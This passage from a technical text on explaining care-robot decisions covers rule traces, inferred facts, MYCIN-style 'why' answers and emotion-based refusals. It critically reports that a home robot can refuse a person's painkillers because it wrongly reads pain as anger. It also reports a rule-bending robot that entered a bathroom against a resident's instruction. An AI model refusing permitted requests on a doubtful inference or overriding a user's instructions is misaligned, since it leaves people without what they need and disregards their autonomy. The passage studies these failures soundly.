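Asking is often the best choice because it may supply the missing information. In the exercise incident the robot does ask, but only because S2's action for "no physical issue" is to ask how the patient is. The rule has no time limit for the reply. If the patient says nothing, the physical issue stays unknown, the software again assumes that there is none, and the robot asks again. The notation used by De Sanctis and colleagues has a construct that would fix this. Under one of their mealtime rules, the robot must gently wake a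 sleeping patient within five minutes or else alert the nurse. S2 could likewise have the robot call the nurse if the patient doesn't answer within one minute.

Software must also avoid treating an unanswered question as a refusal. Another rehabilitation rule has the robot alert the nurse and close the door if the room is too warm, the robot has asked permission to keep the door open, and the patient does not agree. If "agrees" is false until the patient says yes, all three conditions are true as soon as the robot asks, and it would alert the nurse before the patient had time to reply.

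Questions take the patient's time and attention. In a session with twelve rests and the watch off throughout, a robot that asked about every missing input would ask about pain twelve times. By the fifth, the patient might be tapping "I'm fine" without reading the question. Such answers would be worse than none, because the record would show a confirmed "no physical issue" with no sign of doubt. A robot that asked only about decisive gaps would ask after an encouragement that had not worked, which might happen once or never. Asking also fails when the patient cannot answer, and that patient may be the one who most needs help.

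Acting on a default value is quick and disturbs nobody at the time, but the right default can be hard to choose. The safer assumption is "false" for consent but "true" for a physical issue. In the curtains example, assuming that the user is undressed protects privacy, while assuming that the user is not distressed could leave a very upset person in a dark room.

A rough calculation can help designers choose. Let *p* be the probability that a patient in this situation has a physical issue, *L* the harm of missing it and *c* the harm of a needless call to the nurse. If the robot can only call or not call, calling is better when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*c*, or *p* > *c*/(*c* + *L*). If missing an issue is twenty times as bad as a needless call, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5 per cent. Nobody will know these quantities precisely, but the inequality shows that S2's silent "no physical issue" is defensible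 only if physical issues are rare in this situation or needless calls are very harmful.

Doing nothing is also a default, and it can be the wrong one. It needs an explanation because a robot that does nothing might have chosen inaction as the best option or found no acceptable action.

Handing over lets someone who can look at the knee make the decision. But it takes a nurse away from other patients, and in a private home there may be nobody to call. If the robot calls too often, staff may start to ignore it. The alert should also give the reason for the call. Under S2, an alert means that the patient has a physical issue, so a nurse who gets the same alert because a watch is disconnected would arrive expecting an injury. A longer message would let her know what to check: "Patient stopped after seven repetitions and is not replying; watch disconnected; physical condition unknown."

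In the exercise incident, the robot could reasonably ask the patient once, wait a minute and, if there is no answer, call the nurse with that message. This gives the patient a chance to answer, and the robot no longer treats silence as a sign that nothing is wrong.

### When the robot cannot identify its context

Some rules apply only in certain circumstances, such as at night or during a fire. In *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues (2021) give each set of context-specific values a guard, which is a logical formula that should be true when the robot is in the relevant context. When the guard is true, the software changes the values it uses to judge actions.

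In one of their examples, a smart home saves electricity by turning lights off. Turning a light off is worth +1. Poor visibility is worth −10 in the evening, when people need to see, and 0 at night, when they don't. If it is dark outside, turning off the light scores 1 − 10 = −9 in the evening, so the light stays on. At night it scores 1 + 0 = 1, so the light goes off. If the system cannot tell evening from night, the missing context is decisive, just as a missing fact about a patient is.

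The group's prototype, JUNO, would not detect such a gap. In each cycle it updates its beliefs from its sensors and drops any sensor-based belief that the sensors no longer support. It then resets its values to their defaults and applies the changes for every context whose guard is true. It evaluates guards under the closed-world assumption, so it treats an undetected context as absent. If a smoke detector loses power during a fire, JUNO drops its belief in the fire, and with it the special values for fires. It then uses its ordinary values, which place a small penalty on leaving the house.

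This also limits what a formal proof can guarantee. Dennis and colleagues used model checking, an automated search through all of a system's possible behaviours, to prove that whenever the agent believes there is a fire, it eventually tries to evacuate the house. The proof remains valid when the detector is broken, because the agent then doesn't believe there is a fire.

A record should therefore list each relevant guard as true, false or unknown, and identify which set of values or rules the robot used. If the robot used the default, the record should show whether it had ruled out the special contexts or could not check them. Where a guard is unknown, the software can work out which action the robot would take with and without that context and report any difference, as it does for other gaps.

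The rehabilitation rules also have contexts. The first condition in the formal version of S2 includes "it is training time", so if the robot cannot tell whether it is, all of S2 may be in doubt. Suppose a session overruns into lunch and a patient is sitting still at 12:31. During training, S2 might have the robot show the next exercise after a minute. At mealtime, a different rule has it remind a patient who is not yet ready to eat. A useful entry would read: "Context unknown: training or mealtime. Assumed: training. At mealtime the robot would have reminded the patient to eat." If the patient had diabetes and was on a strict diet, the nurse would want to see that entry first.

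## Reporting what the robot inferred

A robot can have a value for every input and still act wrongly because one value was inferred incorrectly. Suppose a patient completes all ten repetitions but the camera software counts nine. Nine is less than ten, so S2 has the robot encourage a patient who has just finished the set. The record shows no missing inputs and a rule that fired as written. An engineer who checks only the logic will find no fault, because the camera software made the error before the rule was applied.

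### Four kinds of inferred fact

Some inferred facts come from perception models, which classify sensor data. For example, motion-recognition software counts a patient's repetitions, and its error rate may change with the lighting, the camera angle or how the patient moves.

Rules derive others, such as "fewer repetitions than expected", which are only as good as the facts the rules start from.

Defaults, such as "no physical issue", rest on no evidence about the patient.

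Carried-over values come from an earlier time, and the software assumes they still hold. At 10:30 the robot established that it was training time, and at 10:42 it still relies on that. Programmers sometimes write this assumption as an inertia axiom, a rule that a value stays the same until something changes it.

The distinction helps a reader decide what to check. The reader should review the video if a classification is doubtful, and check the rule and its inputs if a derivation is. For a default, they should ask the patient, and for a carried-over value, they should first check how old it is. A fact can belong to two kinds. If the software classified a heart rate as normal at 10:38 and still uses that result at 10:42, the record should show both the classification and the delay.

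### What to store with each fact

For every inferred fact, the record needs the method and its version, the evidence, the confidence, the time, and the rules that used the fact.

The software version matters because an update can change the error rate. The video is the best evidence for a repetition count, but keeping it means storing footage of a patient's rehabilitation. Joint positions extracted from the video reveal less and take up less space, but they come from the software being checked, so they cannot show that it labelled a chair leg as a knee.

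*Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (Temel, 2026) describes TRACE, a framework that stores much of this information for a simulated warehouse robot. TRACE records an identifier and a position for each detected object, along with a confidence for every class the object might belong to. It also records which sensors contributed to the detection, how much each contributed, and where in each sensor's field of view the evidence lay. Recording the confidences for all the classes is more useful than recording only the highest, because an engineer who reads "resting 0.55, stretching 0.40, exercising 0.05" can see that the software nearly chose a different label.

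Temel specifies that these confidences have to be calibrated, so about nine in ten facts with a confidence of 0.9 should be true. Many models produce scores that look like probabilities but aren't calibrated.

A derived fact's confidence should be calculated from its inputs. The repetition count example will show how far this confidence can differ from that of the inputs. A default should have no confidence figure unless someone has measured how often it is right, and its entry should give the event that would cancel it, such as a complaint of pain. The entry for a carried-over value should give the time of the original observation, because the time of the decision would make the value look more recent than it is.

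### Dependency records

A fact's provenance is where it came from, when, and how it was processed. A dependency record links each fact to the facts and rules that support it. Truth maintenance uses these links to withdraw conclusions when their support disappears. This record is a made-up example and covers the decision at 10:42:10.

| No. | Fact | Method | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It is training time | Carried over from 10:30:00 | Session schedule |
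| 2 | Not exercising | Motion recognition, 10:42:09 | Camera |
| 3 | Repetitions done: 7 | Motion recognition, 10:41:32 | Camera |
| 4 | Repetitions prescribed: 10 | Read directly | Training plan |
| 5 | Fewer repetitions than expected | Comparison rule | 3, 4 |
| 6 | Already encouraged | Read directly | Robot's log, 10:41:40 |
| 7 | No physical issue | Default | No recorded physical issue |
| 8 | Action: ask through the screen | S2 | 1, 2, 5, 6, 7 |

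Suppose a relative who was watching says that the patient did all ten repetitions, and the nurse enters the correction. The software withdraws fact 3, which removes the support for fact 5 and for the action. With ten repetitions recorded instead of seven, S2 calls for the next exercise.

Fact 6 stays because the robot did encourage the patient, even if it did so because of a wrong count. If the patient really does stop early later in the session, the robot will therefore skip the encouragement and go straight to the question. A designer could avoid this by linking each encouragement to the count that prompted it and having S2 ignore any encouragement whose reason the software has withdrawn.

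Fact 7 is a default that depends on something being absent. If the patient taps "my knee hurts", the software has to withdraw Fact 7 even though every earlier fact is still true. A dependency record therefore has to list what must be absent as well as what must be present.

Facts 2 and 3 come from the same camera. If the relative adds that a chair was in the way, both become doubtful, because a blocked view can make it look as if the patient stopped, and stopped early. Software that treated the two facts as independent would overstate the evidence for the robot's action. Someone reading the record can notice this problem only if the record names the camera.

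TRACE stores similar links in a graph. When the warehouse robot infers that an aisle is blocked, the graph connects that state to the observations behind it and records its probability given the evidence. In one example, the logged reason for stopping is a pedestrian at 1.5 metres with a collision risk of 0.70. The graph shows that the software estimated the distance from a laser scan and then calculated the risk. Without the graph, a reader might take both numbers for measurements.

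### When the camera misses repetitions

The following calculation uses invented figures. Suppose the camera software misses each repetition with probability 0.1, independently of the others, and never counts one that did not happen. The probability that it counts all ten repetitions of a full set is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.35. The probability that it counts too few is

1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.65.

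The software detects nine out of ten repetitions, but it wrongly infers "fewer than expected" for about 65 per cent of full sets, or about eight in a session of twelve. The robot would encourage the patient after the first error and ask how the patient is after each of the others, because S2 sets no time limit on earlier encouragement.

The designers could require at least three missing repetitions before the rule infers that the patient fell short. The probabilities of missing none, one and two repetitions are about 0.349, 0.387 and 0.194, so the error rate for full sets becomes

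1 − (0.349 + 0.387 + 0.194) ≈ 0.07.

That is less than one error in twelve sets, but the robot will overlook some patients who stop early. If a patient does eight repetitions, the new rule detects the early stop only when the camera misses at least one of them, which happens about 57 per cent of the time. Keeping the original rule and improving the camera would be hard, because the software could miss only about one repetition in 200 to bring the error rate for full sets down to 5 per cent.

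The tolerance also relies on the misses being independent. If a patient turns away from the camera for four repetitions in a row, the software counts six and the new rule gives the wrong answer too.

A nurse who reads "Fewer repetitions than expected: true (9 is less than 10)" has no reason to doubt it. A better entry would read "Counted 9 of 10. This version misses about one repetition in ten and undercounts about 65 per cent of full sets." The 65 per cent figure is more important than the miss rate, because a reader who sees only that the software detects 90 per cent of repetitions will probably trust the conclusion. The miss rate must be measured in tests where a person counts alongside the camera, preferably with patients like the ones the robot will assist.

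The entry should also give the count, since a low count is stronger evidence of an unfinished set than one just below the target. A count of nine is equally likely, at about 39 per cent, whether the patient did ten with one missed or nine with none missed. A count of seven is about eight times as likely from a patient who did seven as from one who did ten. In the exercise incident, the robot therefore had fairly good reason to treat the set as unfinished, although the patient could easily have done eight.

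### Refusing a request because of an inferred emotion

An unneeded encouragement is a small annoyance. More is at stake when a robot withholds something from a person because of how the person seems to feel. Tuttösí, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Good Things Come in Trees*, propose a design for a home robot that fetches objects and sometimes refuses to. It uses a behaviour tree, a control structure that runs checks and actions in a set order. Each request goes through these steps:

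1. The tree checks whether the robot already has the information it needs, including the last object requested, the person's identity and emotion, and the context.
2. If the information is absent, the robot tries to obtain it and stores it on a "blackboard", a memory that all parts of the tree can use. If the information is already there, the robot reads it and updates it.
3. The tree checks the request against five policies, which cover recent requests, emotion, the category of object, personal belongings and context.
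4. The robot declines if the request violates any policy, and otherwise fetches the object.

The emotion policy places the person on a grid of valence (how positive or negative the emotion is) and arousal (how strong the physical reaction is). In the red zone, which mostly means extreme anger, the robot usually refuses to bring anyone dangerous objects, such as knives, or mind-altering ones, including medicines with overdose potential. In the orange zone, which includes extreme sadness, the robot makes extra checks, partly to reduce the risk of suicide.

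The group has not tested the design, which assumes that the robot has sensors and algorithms that can supply the emotion. Its steps separate information the robot has from information it lacks, but they treat a doubtful estimate like any other. Once the software has put someone in the red zone, the policy check treats that classification as certain.

A woman with severe back pain might ask for her painkillers with a tense face and a loud voice. The software would then classify her as extremely angry, and the robot would refuse. In this design, the refusal also resets a cool-down period that restricts later requests and lasts four hours for mind-altering objects. A dependency record would link the refusal and the cool-down to the emotion estimate, so that correcting the estimate would cancel both.

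Tuttösí and colleagues defend caution by arguing that the average user can fetch the object themselves. That is fair for users who can walk, but the paper also names people with impaired mobility among those robots could assist, and a refusal may leave them without the object until somebody visits. The stronger argument for caution is that giving tablets to a suicidal person could be fatal, while a mistaken refusal can usually be corrected. I don't expect a better emotion classifier to remove the conflict between these risks, because pain, anger and despair can look alike from across a room.

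Transparency is one of the group's aims, though the text proposes no wording for a refusal. The robot could tell the woman, "I'm not bringing the tablets yet because you sounded upset. I may have got that wrong. Are you in pain, or shall I call your daughter?" She then knows why the robot refused and can dispute the reason or reach someone who can overrule the refusal. "I can't bring that" would give her nothing to correct, and "You are too angry" would present an estimate as a fact and may well make her angry. If visitors are present, the robot should show the reason privately, since an inferred emotion is personal information even if it is wrong.

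Someone who learns the reason could pretend to be calm and ask again. For the most dangerous objects, designers could require a person's approval, which would protect the user better than keeping the reason secret.

The curtain rule uses the same sort of estimate to grant a request, so an error has a different consequence. If the software wrongly classifies an undressed user as highly distressed, the robot opens the curtains.

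### Tracing a belief back through the rules

Roboticists often call the facts in a robot's software its beliefs. Mota and Sridharan (2020), in *Axiom Learning and Belief Tracing for Transparent Decision Making in Robotics*, developed a way for a robot to explain its beliefs and tried it on a Baxter robot that moved objects around a table. To explain a belief, the software finds the rules (which they call axioms) that could have produced it and keeps those whose conditions held at the time. It then explains each of those conditions in the same way, until no further axiom applies.

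In one example, a person asks why the robot did not pick up a white block at the start. The software finds an axiom that the robot cannot pick up an object below another. It traces the statement "the white block is below the green can" to the camera, and the robot answers that it observed the can on the block.

The robot can trace a belief back only as far as its axioms allow. In another example, the robot could not explain why it believed that the white block was on the green can, because it had no axiom about the effect of putting one object on another. After it learned that axiom, it answered that it had put the block there at step 4.

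Mota and Sridharan tested the method with 400 questions about real scenes, including questions about plans, actions and beliefs. With the learned axioms, the answers about beliefs contained all the expected facts and no others. Without those axioms, precision and recall were both about 96 per cent.

These scores show that the software can find the right steps in its own reasoning. They are weaker evidence that the beliefs were true. The software records any high-probability observation as certain, but recognition of spatial relations had an error rate of about 15 per cent. The robot can abandon a conclusion when new information contradicts it, but until then a trace can end in a confident but false "I observed" statement. Keeping the original probability with each observation and including it at the end of the trace would warn the reader that the observation could be wrong.

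### Causal explanations and uncertain beliefs

A causal explanation also identifies what would have led to a different decision. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) presents software that generates such explanations for robots that run on behaviour trees. The robot saves its states and actions as it works. The software builds a causal model from the structure of the tree and a designer's account of how facts affect one another, such as how a user's confusion affects engagement. When someone asks why the robot did one thing instead of another, the software changes one value at a time in the model and checks whether the other action follows. If no single change is enough, it tries combinations.

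The main example is a memory exercise in which a robot shows a sequence of symbols for the user to repeat. When asked why it ended the task, the robot answers that the user's frustration was 0.8, and that it would have repeated the sequence if the frustration had been 0.7 or lower.

The group tested the method on a simulated version of this exercise. They compared a typical user with users who differed in one respect, such as having no memory or being highly frustrated. The robot behaved differently in 196 of 200 comparisons, and each time the explanations included the altered characteristic. They could also include much else, as there were about ten explanations on average and as many as 37. Two fairly small language models, given the same information, identified the altered characteristic in 6 to 53 per cent of cases and sometimes cited variables that did not exist.

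In the simulation, the experimenters set the frustration value, but a real robot would have to estimate it. If its estimate of 0.8 could be off by 0.15, the true value might be as low as 0.65, in which case the robot should have repeated the sequence. The answer "your frustration was 0.8" leaves out this uncertainty. The method assumes that the tree and its environment behave deterministically, and the group left noisy sensors for later work.

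In *Causal Explanations for Robot Decisions and Beliefs*, Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2026) say a robot's explanation should do three things. It should show how uncertainty affected a decision, for instance if the robot chose a path because it was more confident that the path was clear. It should make plain that a belief may be wrong, with wording such as "I thought you were frustrated". It should also hedge claims about what would have happened otherwise. They suggest using a causal Bayesian network, a causal model with probabilities attached, but note that estimating the probabilities correctly is itself a problem. The paper, from March 2026, does not yet report results for explanations under noise.

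It helps for a robot to name the belief behind its action, even while the problem of probabilities remains unsolved. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025), on home robots that choose actions using stored beliefs and goals, recommends that they explain surprising actions by citing the relevant beliefs and intentions. In the paper's example, a robot heads for the dishwasher because it believes the door is closed and intends to open it. If the robot says this, a person who can see that the door is open will spot the mistake at once. Similarly, a patient who did ten repetitions can object when a robot says "I counted seven repetitions", but might not notice the miscount if it said only "keep going, you can do it".

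After someone objects, the robot may be able to look for the cause. Marfil and colleagues discuss systems that recreate a puzzling perception in a simulator and vary the scene until they can explain it. For the exercise incident, the software could place a virtual chair in front of the camera and replay ten repetitions. If the count fell to seven, the chair would be a plausible cause, although the count might also be seven if the patient turned away or moved only slightly.

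## Reporting which rules fired and which were overridden

Even when a robot's facts are correct, a reader may not see how they led to its action. A rule trace shows this by listing what each rule did with the facts. Programmers first built explanations from such traces in the 1970s for MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised doctors on bacterial infections and antibiotics.

### MYCIN's answers to "why" and "how"

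MYCIN used backward chaining. To identify an organism, it looked for rules that could identify one and asked the doctor for any facts they still needed, so every question came from a particular rule. Edward Shortliffe, who worked on the program, added a debugging command that displayed this rule. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a later account by project members, the group realised that the rule would partly justify the question to a doctor if MYCIN printed it in English instead of the programming language LISP. Randall Davis then renamed the command WHY and added another, HOW.

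*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) shows both commands in use. When MYCIN asked whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital, the doctor could type WHY. MYCIN replied that the answer would help determine the organism's category, and printed the rule. It listed the conditions it had already established (the organism's staining, shape and use of oxygen) separately from the one it was asking about. If the doctor typed WHY again, MYCIN moved up a level to the rule that used the category to identify the organism.

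MYCIN's HOW command moved down the chain of reasoning, from a conclusion to its basis. When the doctor asked how MYCIN had established the organism's use of oxygen, the program named the rule responsible. For the staining result, which the doctor had entered, it displayed "You said so" and the number of the question.

These answers came from a "history tree" that MYCIN built during the session. Each node held a goal, such as identifying the organism, and the questions and rules MYCIN had used to pursue it. The tree also recorded which rules had succeeded and why the others had failed.

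### What a trace leaves out

In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey (1983) describes trying to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. One rule was not to prescribe tetracycline, an antibiotic, to a child under eight, because the drug accumulates in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. MYCIN could print the rule but not the reason, because the rule worked without it and nobody had put it in the program.

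The order of a rule's conditions could also reflect a decision that nobody had recorded. MYCIN established that a patient had meningitis before it considered whether the meningitis was bacterial, but it could not explain why it used that order. Similarly, a trace of S2 shows that the robot encourages a patient before it considers physical issues, but not why De Sanctis and colleagues chose that order. A nurse who objects to the order needs to know their reason.

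Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, found a similar gap in a program that recommended doses of the heart drug digitalis. He had medical students and fellows run it and ask questions aloud. One asked why it recommended reducing the dose temporarily. Swartout had to step in and explain that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug. The programmer needed to know this to write the code, but the program could run without it. Swartout compares this to baking a cake without knowing why the recipe includes baking powder.

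The program's traces also contained too much detail. The trace of how it had checked a patient's thyroid function mostly described record-keeping, such as adding a condition to one list and removing it from another. It showed only indirectly that the program was going to reduce the dose.

### Attaching the reasons to the rules

Swartout's solution was XPLAIN, a system that generated the dosing program from medical knowledge and recorded how it did so. Some of that knowledge was causal, for example that low potassium can lead to a dangerous heart rhythm. The rest consisted of general principles, such as giving less of a drug if the patient has a condition that could cause the same dangerous effect as the drug. XPLAIN combined the two kinds of knowledge to derive the step of reducing digitalis when potassium is low.

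If a doctor asked why the new program requested a potassium level, it could reply that it was anticipating digitalis toxicity, describe the danger shared by digitalis and low potassium, and state what it would do if the level was low. XPLAIN also marked the record-keeping steps so that explanations could omit them.

A care-robot team can take a simpler approach and store the reasons alongside each rule. The SLEEC procedure already moves from principles to proxies to rules, so the team will have discussed most of the reasons and only needs to keep them. A constructed entry for the last exception in S2 might read:

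- **Action:** suspend the session and alert the nurse.
- **Purpose:** limit harm to the patient.
- **Reason for its position:** checking after encouragement avoids needless interruptions and helps separate low motivation from a physical problem.
- **Known limit:** the robot's ordinary control software must handle severe physical issues.
- **Approved by:** rule-set owner, for version 1.4.

The team also has to decide how much detail to include. Clancey points out that a causal explanation can always go a level deeper. The one for tetracycline soon reaches the theory of chemical bonding. He suggests that an explanation satisfies people once it connects to something they already understand. Few people, for example, need to be told why black teeth are undesirable. For a nurse, "to avoid interrupting patients unnecessarily" is probably enough.

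The reason given for a rule can be satisfying but false. Teachers long told medical students that "bacteria eat glucose" to help them remember to associate low glucose in the spinal fluid with bacterial meningitis. Clancey notes that biological research has discredited this explanation, although it still works as a memory aid. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey later described rule explanations as design rationales written after the fact, which help people interpret and improve a rule but do not prove it correct. The robot's record should therefore attribute the reason to the designers and leave readers free to reject it.

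Stored reasons can also go out of date. Swartout warns that when programmers write explanatory text separately from the code, either can change without the other. If someone moved the check for physical issues to the start of S2, the entry above would justify an order the robot no longer used. XPLAIN reduced this risk by deriving the code and its explanations from the same knowledge. A team that writes its reasons by hand can link each one to a version of the rule and have the software flag it for review whenever the rule changes.

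### What a rule trace should list

The trace should cover every rule that could have affected the decision, including those that did not fire. Suppose the room in the exercise incident is at 27 degrees and the patient has agreed to keep the door open. The door rule for warm rooms comes close to firing, because only the patient's agreement stops the robot from closing the door and alerting the nurse. The trace for 10:42:10 would look like this.

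| Status | Rule or part of a rule | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Fired | S2, patient already encouraged | Ask through the screen |
| Overridden | S2, show the next exercise | Overridden by the exception for fewer repetitions |
| Overridden | S2, encourage | Overridden by the exception for a patient already encouraged |
| Nearly fired | Door rule | Failed condition: the patient does not agree |
| Could not be evaluated | S2, physical issue | No usable value; assumed false |

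For every overridden action, the trace has to record what overrode it. In S2 this is always an exception clause, but in other robots it may be a separate rule with higher priority. A list of the rules that fired would not distinguish a rule that was overridden from one that never applied.

A rule nearly fires when all its conditions but one are true. MYCIN's history tree could not reliably identify these rules. An entry such as "failed, clause 1" showed which condition stopped the rule, but later conditions might have been false too. To find rules that nearly fired, the software has to evaluate the remaining conditions as well, which takes very little time for nine rules. It should also record how far a measurement was from its threshold, since a room at 25.9 degrees and a room at 18 both fail the test for "too warm".

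In a large rule set, this definition would produce a long list, because every rule whose only condition is false would count as nearly fired. The readable view can include only the rules that would have changed the robot's action and leave the rest in the full record.

Some robots also need a "not tried" status. MYCIN might skip a rule because it did not need the rule's conclusion, or because the rule would have led to circular reasoning. In one session, it could not use a rule about an organism's category because that rule depended on the organism's identity, which MYCIN was still determining.

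When two rules call for the same action, the trace should list both. For example, if a patient is tired and has stopped early, both S2 and the rule for tired patients might call for encouragement. An engineer who changed only S2 would then see no difference in the robot's behaviour.

Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, make a similar distinction for robots that plan several actions ahead. Suppose a principle forbids any plan that contains an inherently bad action, and a plan contains two. Either action is a sufficient reason to reject the plan, but the planner would have to remove both to make it acceptable. An explanation that mentioned only one could lead a person to remove that action and leave the plan still unacceptable.

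### Answering "why not"

MYCIN could also explain why it had not reached a conclusion. When a doctor asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, it searched for every rule that could have identified the organism as streptococcus and found one. The rule required a round organism, and MYCIN had already recorded this condition as false. If the doctor then asked why the organism could not be round, MYCIN answered that it was definitely rod-shaped.

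A nurse might similarly ask why the robot did not call her. At least three of the rehabilitation rules can lead to an alert, so the software has to check them all:

- **S2:** the robot assumed that the patient had no physical issue.
- **Door rule:** the patient agreed to the open door.
- **Mealtime rule for a sleeping patient:** it was not mealtime, and the patient was awake.

All three answers are correct, but the nurse needs the one from S2 first because it depends on a missing input. If the software returned the first failed rule it found, it might report only the door.

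Sometimes a question assumes something false. If a doctor asked why MYCIN had not concluded that an organism was *E. coli* when it had, MYCIN explained how it reached that conclusion. A robot should do the same if a nurse asks why it didn't call and the log shows that it did, so that she knows to look for a lost message.

### Justification trees

Logic-programming tools can organise these answers as justification trees, which arrange the links of a dependency record with the conclusion at the top and its support below. For the question on the screen, the tree looks like this:

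- **Ask through the screen** (S2)
  - It is training time (session schedule)
  - The patient is not exercising (motion recognition)
  - The patient did fewer repetitions than expected
    - Repetitions done: 7 (camera)
    - Repetitions prescribed: 10 (training plan)
  - The robot has already encouraged the patient (robot's log)
  - No physical issue
    - No complaint on record
    - No abnormal watch reading on record

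The tool needs only one rule whose conditions are all true to justify a conclusion, but to justify the absence of a conclusion, it has to find at least one failed condition in every rule that could have produced that conclusion. "No physical issue" depends on absences of this kind, so the tool should add the missing inputs to that branch.

An absence can have several correct justifications. If *r* rules could have produced the conclusion and rule *i* has *fᵢ* failed conditions, a tool that chooses one failed condition from each rule has *f₁* × *f₂* × … × *fᵣ* possible justifications. For the missing call to the nurse, S2 and the door rule each have one failed condition and the mealtime rule has two, which gives 1 × 1 × 2 = 2 justifications. Ten rules with three failed conditions each would give 59,049 justifications. The tool therefore needs a policy for choosing among them, such as putting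 decisive missing inputs first.

In answer-set programming, the designer writes rules, and a program called a solver searches for answer sets. An answer set is a collection of facts that satisfies all the rules, and in which every fact has support that does not depend on the fact itself. The solver normally returns the facts without their derivations. An explanation tool can reconstruct a fact's derivation by finding a rule that produces the fact and whose conditions hold in the answer set, then doing the same for those conditions. This builds a tree, which the tool rejects if any fact in it supports itself. Tools that work backward from a question can build the tree during the search.

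The same rules may have more than one answer set. Suppose one rule has the robot encourage the patient unless it is asking a question, and another has it ask a question unless it is encouraging the patient. One answer set contains the encouragement and the other contains the question, and each has a complete justification tree. Neither tree shows why the robot chose one answer set over the other, so the record also has to include how it chose, even if the software took the first answer set it found.

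### A robot that can bend its rules

In S2, an exception can override the usual action only if somebody wrote it in advance. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (Ramanayake and Nallur, 2024) describes a simulated robot that can also override a rule because a care expert approved of a similar decision.

The robot reminds an elderly resident to take medication. The resident can snooze or acknowledge the reminder. If they acknowledge it but the robot does not detect them taking the medication, the robot can remind them again, record the incident for a care worker to review later, or alert the care worker at once. An immediate alert may protect the resident's health, but it interferes with their autonomy.

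The robot has two rules:

1. It must not disobey the user's instructions.
2. If the resident acknowledged the reminder but did not take the medication, it must report this to the care worker.

It evaluates each possible action in four steps:

1. A rule checker logs the identifiers of any rules that the action would break.
2. Another module scores the action for its effect on the resident's wellbeing and autonomy. Obeying an instruction scores 1 for autonomy, for example, while recording an incident scores 0.5 and reporting it scores −0.7.
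3. The software retrieves the three most similar cases from a collection of expert judgements. Each case gives an opinion on whether an action was acceptable and the value behind that opinion, such as wellbeing.
4. If the rules and the expert opinion agree, the software follows them. If they disagree, it bends the rule only if doing so fits the robot's "character", a group of settings for how much the robot values autonomy and wellbeing and how much risk it accepts.

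The third step gives more weight to similar cases. Each case's weight is one divided by its distance from the current situation, capped at 10. At distances of 0.05, 0.4 and 0.5, the weights would be 10, 2.5 and 2, so the closest case would outweigh the other two combined. The software logs each case's identifier and distance, so an engineer can see when one old judgement decided the outcome.

The robot explains its decision by filling in one of six fixed sentences. They cover these situations.

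| Does the action break a rule? | Expert opinion | Decision | Reason in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Desirable | Allow it | It greatly helps one value, does little harm to the others and carries an acceptable risk |
| Yes | Desirable | Refuse it | The risk is too high |
| Yes | Desirable | Refuse it | The trade-off between values does not justify bending the rule |
| No | Undesirable | Refuse it | The risk is too high |
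| No | Undesirable | Refuse it | It does too much harm to the value behind the expert's opinion |
| No | Undesirable | Allow it | The trade-off between values does not justify bending the rule |

The table shows that the robot can bend its rules by doing something they forbid or by refusing to do something they allow.

Ramanayake and Nallur simulated six cases with four characters. In every case, the resident kept snoozing and acknowledging the reminders without taking the medication. One robot strongly favoured autonomy and accepted high risk. In case 1, the medication had little effect on health, as with a painkiller, and the resident had missed no earlier doses. This robot followed up twice and then recorded the incident instead of reporting it. That broke rule 2, but the expert opinion also favoured recording. In case 3, the medication was vital, as with insulin, and a missed dose could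 be fatal. The expert opinion agreed with rule 2, and the same robot alerted the care worker the first time the resident acknowledged a reminder without taking the medication.

Two ethicists rated the behaviour from 1, completely unacceptable, to 5, highly acceptable. They gave this robot 4 and 5 in case 1, and 5 and 4 in case 3. Another robot favoured autonomy but accepted very little risk. In case 1 it refused to record the incident because of the risk and kept reminding the resident, and both ethicists gave it a 3. The two robots had the same rules and the same stored cases, so a reader needs their risk settings to understand why they behaved differently. The fixed sentences mention an accepted level of risk but do not include its value.

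Only one of the 48 ratings was below 3, and it was for repeated reminders. The results are encouraging, but they come from two people and measure more than ethical acceptability. Ramanayake and Nallur asked the ethicists to take each robot's character into account, and one ethicist gave both autonomy-focused robots a 3 in case 5 because the robots had not favoured autonomy strongly enough. The ethicists rated the robots' behaviour, not the sentences explaining it.

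The sentences refer to the opinion of "experts", but Ramanayake and Nallur consulted only one practitioner, who had more than ten years' experience in care facilities. Agreement among three retrieved cases therefore shows only that one person was consistent, but a care worker could easily mistake it for a professional consensus.

None of the six sentences also fits a decision on which the rules and the expert opinion agree, such as the urgent alert sent to the care worker in case 3. The robot could state that the resident had acknowledged a reminder for a vital medication, that it had not detected them taking it, and that rule 2 required a report.

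None of the sentences reports missing inputs. If the robot has not seen the resident take their medication, it assumes they haven't taken it, even though they might have swallowed the tablet in another room. Missing information also affected an earlier robot by the same researchers, described in *Implementing Pro-social Rule Bending in an Elder-care Robot Environment*. A resident told that robot not to follow them into the bathroom and then stayed there longer than usual. In one simulation the resident was only taking their time, but the robot went in anyway, violating their autonomy for no benefit. An explanation should first mention that the robot went in because it could not see whether the resident was safe.

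Ramanayake and Nallur chose case retrieval for the earlier robot partly because it can work with incomplete data. This helps the robot keep operating, but the software can also return an expert opinion when it has only some of the facts about a situation. The explanation should therefore list any information missing from the comparison. For case 1, a better explanation would be: "I recorded a possible missed painkiller instead of reporting it, which breaks rule 2. One care practitioner approved of this in a similar case. I did not see the resident take the tablet, but they may have taken it out of my view."

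### Learning a robot's principles from its explanations

Krarup and colleagues tested whether people could use explanations to predict a robot's moral judgements. They recruited 300 people online and analysed the responses of 245, after excluding those who took less than three minutes or more than 30.

Participants first read about a runaway trolley heading for five people. A man can pull a lever to divert it to another track, where it will kill one person. Each participant then read a robot's judgement of what the man may do, based on one of these principles:

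- **Deontology:** an action is permissible unless it is inherently bad. Pulling a lever is not inherently bad, so the man may pull it.
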